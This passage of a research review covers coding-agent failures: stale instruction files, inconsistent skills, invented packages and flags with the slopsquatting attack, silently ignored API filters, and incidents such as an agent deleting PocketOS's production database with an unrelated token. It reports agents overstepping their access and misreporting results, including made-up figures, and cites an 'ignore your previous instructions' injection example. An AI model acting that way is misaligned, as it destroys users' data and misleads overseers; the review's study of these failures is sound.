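Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction in a user message, but the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same ranking gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code it once described.

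To test this, they added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing modules, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

The result fits the explanation but doesn't isolate it, because every run gave the model the stale line as an instruction. A better test would also deliver the same line as tool output. Following the file may also be reasonable, since "Use print() for progress messages" could record a decision that the team hasn't yet carried out, and the model can't tell from the wording alone whether the file or the code is newer. The file was outdated in all 40 projects, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the added sentence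 would do where the code needs to change.

### Skills whose parts disagree

Wrong documentation does not always spoil the result. The preprint *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An automated audit and manual checks confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, and about two-thirds of the skills had at least one. For instance, the instructions for a chart-drawing skill require sorted data, but its example script does not sort it.

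Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency in a skill. The user's request led naturally to the faulty part of the skill, and the input was large enough that doing the work by hand took more effort than using the skill. Three models each attempted every task three times without the skill, three times with the original skill, and three times with a copy in which the researchers had fixed only the inconsistency. A program checked the output. If a relevant check failed with the original skill and passed with the fixed one, the researchers concluded that the agent had failed because it followed the mistake.

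| Model | Score without skill | Score with original skill | Score with repaired skill | Followed the mistake into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 of 147 runs | 40 of 147 runs |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 of 147 runs | 33 of 147 runs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 of 147 runs | 82 of 147 runs |

The score is the share of checks passed. Even a faulty skill was better on average than none.

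The agents followed the mistake and failed as a result in 97 of 441 runs (22%). In another 241 runs (55%), the mistake caused no such failure. In most of these, the agent triggered the faulty behaviour but its output still passed. In the others, the agent avoided the faulty part, never read the skill, or used it without any effect on the checks. The remaining 103 runs failed a relevant check with both versions.

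The agents read the skill in 97% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. The type of mistake also affected the results. Instructions that described behaviour the code didn't have led to 41 of the 97 failures, while agents recovered in 13 of the 18 runs where the instructions directly contradicted the code. A missing step, such as the sorting in the chart skill, could be harder to notice because it may not produce an error.

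Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the mistakes, so 22% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Many ordinary requests would never reach the faulty part of a skill.

### Why the two results differ

The main reason is that the studies count different things. Xu and Wu count every choice that matches the stale file, even if the program works. Without the added sentence, 143 of 160 runs still passed all tests. If they had counted only runs with failed tests, as Fan and colleagues in effect did, their result would have looked much less alarming. But choices that pass the tests can still cause problems, because someone may later have to make the new code consistent with the rest of the project.

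Agents also had different opportunities to discover the mistake. A program that uses `print` runs as well as one that uses `logging`, so nothing goes wrong while the agent works. A wrong instruction in a skill can lead to an error or to output that doesn't fit the user's request, and the agent can then try something else.

How the text reached the model may also matter. Fan and colleagues' agents mostly opened the skill files themselves, so the text arrived as tool output, which according to Xu and Wu carries less authority than an instruction file. Neither study tested the same mistake both as tool output and in an instruction file, so the size of this effect is unknown. Xu and Wu's models were newer than Fan and colleagues' but followed the faulty text more often, so weaker models don't explain the difference.

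### When agents open the documentation

In these experiments, the relevant text was already in the context or in a file that the task led to. In everyday work, an agent often has to decide whether to look something up. The preprint *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions with 94,813 recorded events. Only 3,033 events (3.2%) involved documentation, and in almost half of those the agent was writing it. Of the 1,615 events in which agents read or searched documentation, only 2.3% involved API references, which describe how to call a program's functions. More than half involved instruction files or the agents' own working notes.

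Agents mostly consulted documentation on their own initiative (62.5% of consultations), and only 9.7% of consultations followed a failure. After a failed test, build or tool call, agents read documentation first in 109 of 2,034 cases (5.4%). They were more likely to read the code (31.0%) or try again (19.9%). In the three events after a consultation, they ran tests less often than at other times. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check whether code was correct.

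These figures don't show that agents ignore manuals. The recordings cover files in the project's repository, but not web pages, comments inside code or anything the model remembers from training. Running `man find` to read the manual for the `find` command would probably not count. The harness also loads instruction files automatically, which the data doesn't record.

### Documentation that helped on one product and hindered on another

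Looking something up in the documentation takes time and may not help. In one experiment, Bechard and colleagues gave agents a command line and access to three business systems, with or without a local copy of the official documentation. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the systems. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| System | Tasks | Sonnet 4.6 without documentation (%) | Sonnet 4.6 with documentation (%) | Opus 4.6 without documentation (%) | Opus 4.6 with documentation (%) |
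|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | 73.6 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| GitLab | 192 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| ERPNext | 207 | 67.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 76.3 |

Access to documentation lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on ServiceNow by 6.3 points and raised it on ERPNext by 4.7. Bechard and colleagues compared the runs and found that the two sets of documentation were structured differently. ServiceNow's is mostly for people using the web interface, and its API pages list everything the system offers without indicating what to use for common jobs. Agents used many of their calls to search it and then chose needlessly complicated methods. Each ERPNext page describes one type of record, its fields and how to create it, which is close to what an agent needs to make a call.

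The models may also have known ServiceNow and GitLab better from their training data, as the researchers acknowledge, and so had less to gain from reading the documentation. The amount of text could matter too, since ServiceNow's documentation has about 61,000 pages and ERPNext's has about 5,400.

Chance could account for much of the gain on ERPNext and some of the loss on ServiceNow, because a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points on the 207 ERPNext tasks and 2.5 on the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same pages, showed neither effect, gaining 2.1 points on ServiceNow and losing half a point on ERPNext.

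## Calls to functions, options and packages that do not exist

An agent can also call something that doesn't exist, such as a function that the harness doesn't offer, a parameter missing from the schema, an option that a program lacks or a package that nobody has published. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations, their general term for plausible but false output from a language model. Many of these calls fail immediately, which wastes time but does no damage. Others run and do something the agent didn't intend.

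### Four kinds of invented name

A call to a function that doesn't exist usually fails at once. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples `wipe_disk`, an invented name, and `read_files`, which is close to a real tool's name. The harness looks for the name in its list of tools, finds nothing and returns an error. In the 4,388 logged conversations that Kovalenko and Redchych used to work out the effects of BFCL's functions, 464 calls named functions that don't exist.

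With an invented parameter, the outcome depends on how strictly the software checks its input. JSON Schema, the language in which MCP tools declare their parameters, accepts undeclared ones unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. The definition of `run_command` in the first section declares only `command` and doesn't include that setting, so this call fits its schema:

```json
{
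  "name": "run_command",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "find . -name '*.tmp' -delete",
    "dry_run": true
  }
}
```

The agent expects a list of the files that the command would delete. A server that ignores unknown arguments deletes them.

A command-line flag is an option, such as `-n`, that changes what a program does. Most programs reject flags they don't recognise. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), a model attacking a test network added `--dev eth1` to make a tool use a particular network card, though the tool had no such option. Invented flags are riskier when they are words after a single dash, because many Unix programs read each letter as a separate flag. For example, an agent that wants matching lines with their numbers might run `grep -line error app.log`. The search program `grep` has no `-line` option, but the command runs without an error because `grep` reads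 it as `-l -i -n -e`. It then ignores capitalisation and prints only the file's name.

Packages are bundles of code that programmers publish in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An install command fails if nobody has registered the package name, but if somebody has, it installs whatever they published. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. The `pywfm` package exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

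An agent can also invent a value for a real parameter. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched for a station called `BOND-1`, which didn't exist. It got zero rows and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The real station had the worst defect record on its line that week. Across 72 calls in a controlled experiment, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

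Agents find it harder to recover from wrong parameters than from choosing the wrong tool. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) compared the two errors. Choosing the wrong tool lowered success by less than 8%, because the agents often noticed and switched. Parameter errors mostly lowered it by more than 12%, because the agents trusted the result and continued. Larger models were much better at handling empty parameters, but hardly better at handling wrong values.

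### Why models produce plausible names

A model generates a name in pieces called tokens. The probability of a name made of tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, given the preceding text *c*, is

*P*(name | *c*) = *p*(*t*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × *p*(*tₙ* | *c*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*₋₁)

Training tends to raise this probability for names that occur often in real code. But it can be high for a name that has never occurred, if each piece fits the usual conventions. Many npm packages that extend the web framework Express have names starting with `express-`, so `express-fastrouter` looks like a reasonable name for a package that speeds up its routing. The model calculates the probability without looking the name up in a registry or in the harness's list of tools. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the usual training objectives would lead to some errors even if the training data contained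 none.

Python packages can have different names for installing and importing, which adds to the problem. A program loads the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. A model that has seen the import statement many times could easily suggest `pip install cv2`. The mismatch can also mislead researchers, who may count a correct import as an invented package.

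### Rates on ordinary programming questions

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

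Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered about 40,000 prompts, split evenly between Python and JavaScript.

| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions (%) | Answers with at least one invented name (%) |
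|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 |

These figures come from a November 2026 revision of the preprint. Earlier versions, from May onwards, gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10% of mentions. The rates fell after Churilov checked every name against the live registries and removed import names that belonged to real packages. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

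The best of these models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was close to the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models that Spracklen and colleagues found has disappeared, at least for this model. The newer models may look better than they are because their training data could include the prompts, which have been public since January 2025. The models had no tools, so the rates don't apply directly to an agent that can search a registry before it installs anything.

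The rate also depends on the questions. Across the five models, it was 2.3 to 3.1% of mentions on the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8 to 5.4% on questions written by a model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented packages on 189 everyday Python tasks, after allowing for import names that differ from package names.

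### The same names recur

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of the 6,363 mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests two reasons. Models learn from much the same public tutorials and forum posts, some of which use informal names for packages. They also extend real conventions too far. For example, JavaScript programs that use the Ember framework import a module called `@ember/service`, so a model may tell the user to install it, although Ember ships that module only as part of its main package. Just over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

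Attackers can exploit invented package names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues describe the attack in a short version of their study for USENIX, an association of computing researchers. The attacker asks a model for code, notes a package name that it invents, publishes malicious code under that name, and waits for another user's model to suggest it. Hillah and colleagues recount that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting" in April 2025. If a model made up a different name every time, registering one would be nearly useless. Registration is free, and a name that five models share can reach the users of four companies.

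Churilov was able to observe how often people register such names because the list of shared names was public by mistake for six months. In that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%. The published names were registered no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

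### When the request contains the invented name

Dasu and colleagues reversed the experiment by making up the names themselves and testing whether models would notice. Their benchmark has 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, including some for impossible algorithms, and 91 similar requests that are possible. They tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

In one request, a user with a deadline wanted to load a program's settings from a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 went along with the request, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an installation command, a list of configuration options and a security tip. In another request, the user wanted to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, an invented Rust compiler flag. Again, 16 models failed to object, and gpt-oss 120B added a troubleshooting table for the flag.

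Across all models, 94% of answers to requests for nonexistent npm packages treated the package as real. The rate was 87% for Rust packages, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java interfaces. The five largest models still failed on 85% of the npm and Rust requests. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The tests included no closed commercial models, so the results may not hold for them.

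DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies. It invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned on Churilov's prompts, but accepted the invented package in all 22 npm and Rust requests from Dasu and colleagues. (Churilov may have tested a slightly different version, because DeepSeek doesn't fix model versions in its public service.) The two results measure different events. On a neutral prompt, the model chooses the packages, and for most tasks it can choose a popular one that it has seen many times. Each correct mention lowers the rate of invented packages. When the prompt contains a false name, the model has to recognise that the name is false and contradict the user, but the most probable continuation of a request to use a package is code that uses it.

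Whether models catch a nonexistent package depends heavily on whether its name looks wrong. They went along with a misspelling of a real package in only 14% of cases. Failure rates also varied with the phrasing of the request. Over the whole benchmark, models failed on 64% of requests that presented the task as an example for internal documentation, and on about 43% of those that sounded like a learner's question. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

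In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) observed a similar range within one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. After a retry, their detector still flagged a package on 0–10% of prompts for routine tasks and 40–73% of prompts designed to provoke invented packages. These rates are probably too high, because half of the flagged names existed on PyPI and the most frequent one, `pil`, may come from correct code that imports the Pillow library as `PIL`.

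The low rate is the better guide when an agent chooses its own packages, while the high rate becomes relevant when it gets a false name from a user, a web page or an old instruction file.

### Few measurements of invented flags and parameters

Invented flags and parameters have received much less study. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out that BFCL gives each call a single score for the correctness of all its arguments, which doesn't separate an invented parameter from a wrong value. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, 35.9% of the model's commands were invalid, but that figure also includes missing options and other mistakes.

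The closest figure to a rate comes from *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which examined 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. It confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) relied on something that didn't exist. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43% of these calls, missing modules or packages for 24%, and missing functions or other symbols in code for 17%. Another 13%, or about 1% of all calls, broke a tool's schema, and these came from only 101 runs. *StateMirror* doesn't list invented flags separately. It also found candidates by searching error messages, so its data would not include a flag that ran with the wrong effect, like `-line`.

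Errors slow agents down even when they do no damage. When the agents recovered from an error, they needed a median of three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command correctly.

### Replacing a missing function with a destructive one

An agent that lacks the function it needs may call a real one that does something else, instead of inventing one. One BFCL variant withholds a needed function and supplies it in a later turn. Until then, the model should say that it can't continue.

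Kovalenko and Redchych found that unrequested destructive calls rose when a function was missing, from 17 to 129 for xLAM-2-3B, from 21 to 118 for Granite-3.2-8B and from 48 to 104 for Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Both xLAM models lost more than 20 points in the missing-function category under effect safety.

Suppose a user wants a report copied to another folder, but the available tools don't include a copy function. One agent calls an invented `duplicate_file` and gets an error, leaving the report where it is. A second agent uses the move function and gets a success message, but the report is no longer in its original folder. A benchmark that counts only calls to nonexistent functions would score the second agent higher.

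### What the remedies guarantee

Constrained decoding can prevent calls to invented functions. At every step, the software gives zero probability to any token that can't continue a valid call, and the model chooses from the rest. If the schema lists the available tools, the model can't produce any other name. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tried this with nine small models, and each wrote a valid call in all 8 trials. But their schema required a call on every turn, so the models had no way to finish, and the weaker ones continued for 600 to 900 turns.

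A schema that also allowed a final answer might avoid these loops. Without that option, an agent that needs a missing function can't invent a name or decline, so it has to call the wrong function. The schema also doesn't restrict the flags inside the string that `run_command` receives. *Closed-World Resolution* notes that no schema check can detect when the model has confused two tools if the arguments meant for one also satisfy the other's schema.

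Other systems check a finished call before it runs. Shan and colleagues built one that extracts the conditions a call depends on, such as the existence of a file or module, and tests them without changing anything. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct. Its combined score for precision and recall implies it found about 72% of the faulty calls. In 79 tasks where agents had made such errors, it cut running time by 15.8% and tokens by 11.8%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

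*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the flags in shell commands with those in each program's help text and manual. This caught 91.6% of the invalid flags. The complete checker also wrongly rejected 10% of valid commands, always because it had failed to extract a real flag from the help text. Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

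A real flag passes this check even if it does the wrong thing. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for security tools, includes a request to run the version-control program Git in the directory `/home/user/project`. The correct command uses `git -C`, which changes the working directory. The benchmark's reference answer used `--work-tree`, which changes where Git looks for the project's files but doesn't change the working directory. Reviewers found the mistake by reading the command.

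Registry checks have the same limitation, because they reject a package that nobody has registered but accept one that an attacker has. Hillah and colleagues therefore also checked a package's age, number of releases and named author. This raised ten more warnings about two real packages, neither of which they judged malicious. Some false answers also contain no false package name. In 18% of the failures on nonexistent packages and features, the models in the study by Dasu and colleagues wrote ordinary working code but claimed that it used the invented item.

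Retrieved documentation can give the model the correct names before it writes a call, or help it repair the call afterwards. Dasu and colleagues mention a repair tool that replaces an unknown function with the real one whose name is most similar. This works for a typing error, but if the requested function never existed, the repaired code runs and does something other than what the user asked for.

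Developers can also train models to decline. The 17 models could probably decline more often without becoming too cautious, since they wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled. In 19% of their failures, they warned that the item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. Other training may have the opposite effect. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), training that improved a model's reasoning also increased tool hallucination, even when the training used only mathematics problems without tools.

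One method, which Churilov attributes to Spracklen, Aghazadeh and others, labels each package name a model generates as real or invented by checking the registry, then trains the model to avoid the invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name, its label changes to "real" and the training no longer discourages it. At the rate Churilov measured, this would affect few labels. But even without attackers, the registry shows only that a package exists, so `pywfm` would count as a valid answer to the question about oscilloscope files.

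## Wrong assumptions about defaults and scope

A call can run without an error and still do something the agent didn't expect. The agent may be wrong about the default that applies when it leaves out an argument. It may be wrong about the call's scope, for example by deleting a disk that a live system depends on. Or it may send an argument that the service doesn't recognise and assume that the service applied it.

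One of these errors can lead to another. If a service ignores a filter it can't parse, the call runs as if the agent had left the filter out, and a call without a filter usually covers every record. A search then returns too many records, and a bulk deletion that handled filters the same way would delete too many.

### Four searches that all succeeded

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) called a commercial people-search service four times. The service uses `vp` for a vice president and `51,200` for a range of 51 to 200 employees. All four calls returned HTTP 200, the web's standard success code, and no error message.

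| Call | Company size | Seniority | Records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

The second call uses a reasonable synonym that fits the schema, which declares seniority only as a string. An agent that made this call could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third call has a hyphen instead of a comma. It returned as many records as the fourth, which had no size filter, so the server evidently discarded the range. If the first count is right, 132,467 of the 160,884 records (82%) don't match the requested size. Li and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous, because an empty result at least looks suspicious.

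No one could detect the discarded range from the third response alone. The test compares three calls: *C* leaves the filter out, *A* adds it with a valid value, and *B* adds it with an altered value. If *N* is the number of results, then for company size

*N*(*C*) = 160,884, *N*(*A*) = 28,417, *N*(*B*) = 160,884

The test works only if *N*(*A*) and *N*(*C*) differ. If every vice president worked at a company with 51 to 200 employees, the two counts would be equal, and a working filter would look the same as an ignored one. Here they differ, so *N*(*B*) = *N*(*C*) means the server ignored the altered value. If *N*(*B*) had equalled *N*(*A*), that would have meant the server read the hyphen correctly.

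Two different searches can return the same number of records, so Li and colleagues also compared the first five records of each. The data can also change on its own: one service's count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between two calls. They therefore made call *C* twice to measure that change. Of the 135 parameters they tried, they excluded 42 because even a valid value made no visible difference. Some of those may be filters that the service always ignores, so the test probably misses some failures.

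### Results from 27 vendors

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Excluding calls that the server interpreted correctly, all 111 calls ended in an error when the schema defined the permitted values, but 44 of 61 failed without returning an error when only the written description stated them.

The contrast is only partly evidence of how the vendors behave. The researchers reached every service through Monid, a commercial gateway with which they are affiliated, and Monid's software rejected 110 of the 111 calls before they reached a vendor. The experiment therefore shows that software can enforce a rule written in a schema but not one written in a sentence. It doesn't show what the vendors would have done with the rejected calls. The 44 silent failures do reflect the vendors' behaviour, because those calls passed Monid's check.

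Many schemas contain few rules that software can enforce. Li and colleagues found that 84.8% of parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had no constraint that a program could check, although some of these parameters, such as free-text searches, may not need one. In 40.1% of the API descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

A call with an unknown parameter name can also succeed. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services through the same gateway, one call ended in an error and four returned normal results. An agent that misspells the name of a filter may therefore get unfiltered results.

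### How agents handled the empty results

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models requests in ordinary English. One parameter filtered people by department. Its description gave a single example, "executive", but the service accepted at least 18 terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service didn't accept, such as `engineering`, and got no results. They failed in 9 of 178 attempts with two other parameters, whose descriptions gave the vocabulary more fully. After the researchers listed the accepted departments in the schema, the models failed in 0 of 89 attempts with the department parameter.

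Of the 94 runs that ended with no records, only 11 included a second attempt with a different filter value. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Another model removed the filter while trying to fix its search and got 42,619,384 records.

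An undocumented value does no harm if the model can guess it. Another service accepted only standard language codes without listing them, and every model correctly sent `en`, `es` or `fr`. But an incomplete list can mislead models if it looks complete. The description of a car-search tool gave the condition as "used or new", but the service also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for these cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts. Comparing the results with an unfiltered search can't reveal this error, because the `used` filter worked, even though the user had asked for a different one.

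### Documentation with one wrong filter name

An agent that follows a tool's documentation exactly can still send an unrecognised argument if the documentation is wrong. In the preprint *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with no warning, while the other five rejected the unknown names. One of the ten, ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

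The researchers then had agents answer five counting questions on each of nine APIs: NCBI's gene database, UniProt, Europe PMC, GBIF, Zenodo, ChEMBL, arXiv, DataCite and iNaturalist. The agents received either correct documentation or a version with one filter name slightly wrong. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that the service would ignore each wrong name. They tested seven open-weight models (including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b) and three versions of GPT-5.6.

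With correct documentation, the open models answered 92.1% of the questions correctly and the GPT-5.6 models answered 100% correctly. The table shows the results with the wrong filter name.

| Protection | Open models, wrong answers (%) | Open models, correct answers (%) | GPT-5.6, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 3.5 | 57.8 |
| Parameter check alone | 21.0 | 70.8 | Not tested |
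| SilentGuard | 21.3 | 69.5 | 8.9 |

The parameter check rejects any call with a parameter that isn't in the API's published list, and returns the list to the agent. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues propose, also tests the results. For example, it repeats a query with a different filter value. If the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter, and the harness withholds the count from the agent.

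On these questions, all of the improvement came from the simple check. It helped most where the correct parameter name was on the list. NCBI, UniProt, Europe PMC and arXiv instead expect filters in the search text, as in `human[orgn]`, so an agent still has to work out this notation after its wrong parameter is removed. With SilentGuard, the open models gave wrong answers in 29 to 57% of runs on these four APIs and in no more than 6% on the other five.

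The parameter check also can't detect a wrong value under a valid name. With the parameter check alone, every answer was wrong when the documentation for iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings, gave dates in a format that the service ignores. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of all answers were correct. In the rest, the agent said it couldn't determine the count.

The 89.8% figure shows how rarely the agents recovered from the error, even though a count in the millions might have raised doubts. The researchers planted the error in every run, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday use.

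A second experiment, on a simulated catalogue of 400 records, used a test that needs no knowledge of the correct answer. Let *T* be the count without a particular condition, *N* the count with it, and *M* the count with its opposite. Every record either meets the condition or doesn't, so

*N* + *M* = *T*

If the server ignores the condition, all three queries return *T*. The left side is then 2*T*, and the test fails unless *T* is zero. (The equation can also fail on a working service if some records have no value for the field in question.)

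The researchers built faults into the catalogue's server, most of which this test could detect. Without protection, the seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the faulty runs. When the harness withheld any count that failed the test, the rate fell to 1.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count. When the harness instead gave the agents the count with a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%.

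### Arguments left out

The people search included every company size by default. Many search tools also have a default number of results per page, so an agent that counts the records it receives may report the page size as the total. Asking for a larger page doesn't always help. When Dip and colleagues requested more records than an API allows, 6 of 14 APIs returned fewer than requested and reported success.

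In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases that agents can use as tools. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call to one of 15 databases seemed to succeed but the information was incomplete or unclear. They traced 52 cases to the databases' APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects those APIs to the agent. The API for EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, limited the number of results, and the agent presented them as complete. The researchers tested for problems they already suspected from the documentation and code, so the total doesn't show how often ordinary calls fail.

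Sometimes leaving an argument out is the right choice. When Li and colleagues showed the models all 20 parameters of the people-search tool, two models in every call filled in a value they couldn't have known, such as the marker for the next page of results. Five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the documentation didn't mention wildcards.

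### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. When it found that login credentials didn't match, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did so with one request, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

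Crane and Railway both published the command, which contains the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume identifier but doesn't name an environment. The identifier alone determined what Railway would delete, and it belonged to the production volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane is the only source for this explanation, and a model's later account is weak evidence of what led to the call.

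The deletion also extended to the backups. Crane quotes a sentence in Railway's documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's public statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the call made the backups appear unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

The token's scope was also wider than Crane expected. He had created it to manage web domains, and says Railway didn't warn him that it could delete volumes too. He claims Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab disputes this and lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

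Railway's default also depended on whether a deletion went through the web dashboard or the API. Customers could recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through the dashboard, but an API deletion took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference and quoted the API documentation's warning that the call is permanent. An agent that had read only about the 48-hour window could have expected to be able to undo an API deletion.

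Crane wrote his post before anyone knew whether the data had survived, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered the database and now applies its 48-hour delay to API deletions as well.

### Moving files to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had lost his files. Slashdot reported that he had asked it to move them into a new folder, which he then couldn't find. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which summarises his report, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote every file except one.

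The Windows command `move notes.txt archive` moves the file into `archive` if that folder exists. Otherwise, it renames the file to `archive`, according to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command. The command is the same in both cases, so the agent can't know its effect without knowing whether the folder exists.

If the agent then runs `move draft.txt archive`, the second file would also be named `archive`, a name the first file already has. The result depends on the shell. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` in the older Command Prompt prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless the user has turned the prompt off with `/y` or a system setting. In PowerShell, `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`. Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes the same mistake, in which the first file takes the missing folder's name and the command then displays an error because that file already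 exists.

Neither documented default would silently overwrite one file after another. Gupta's report includes what he presents as a record of the PowerShell session, but PowerShell's default would have left the remaining files in place. An option that forces overwriting could explain the loss, but that is speculation. Gemini's apology, quoted in a discussion on frontpage, offered a different guess, that creating the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location".

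The claim that the files overwrote one another therefore rests on Gupta's account. The renaming is documented behaviour, and the agent could have avoided it by checking that the folder existed before moving the first file.

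## Predicting what a command will do before it runs

An agent that predicts a command's effect before running it can avoid mistakes like the one with `move`. Researchers test this ability by giving a model a state *s* and a call *x*, and asking it to predict the result *r*, the new state *s*′, or both. They call a model that makes such predictions a world model.

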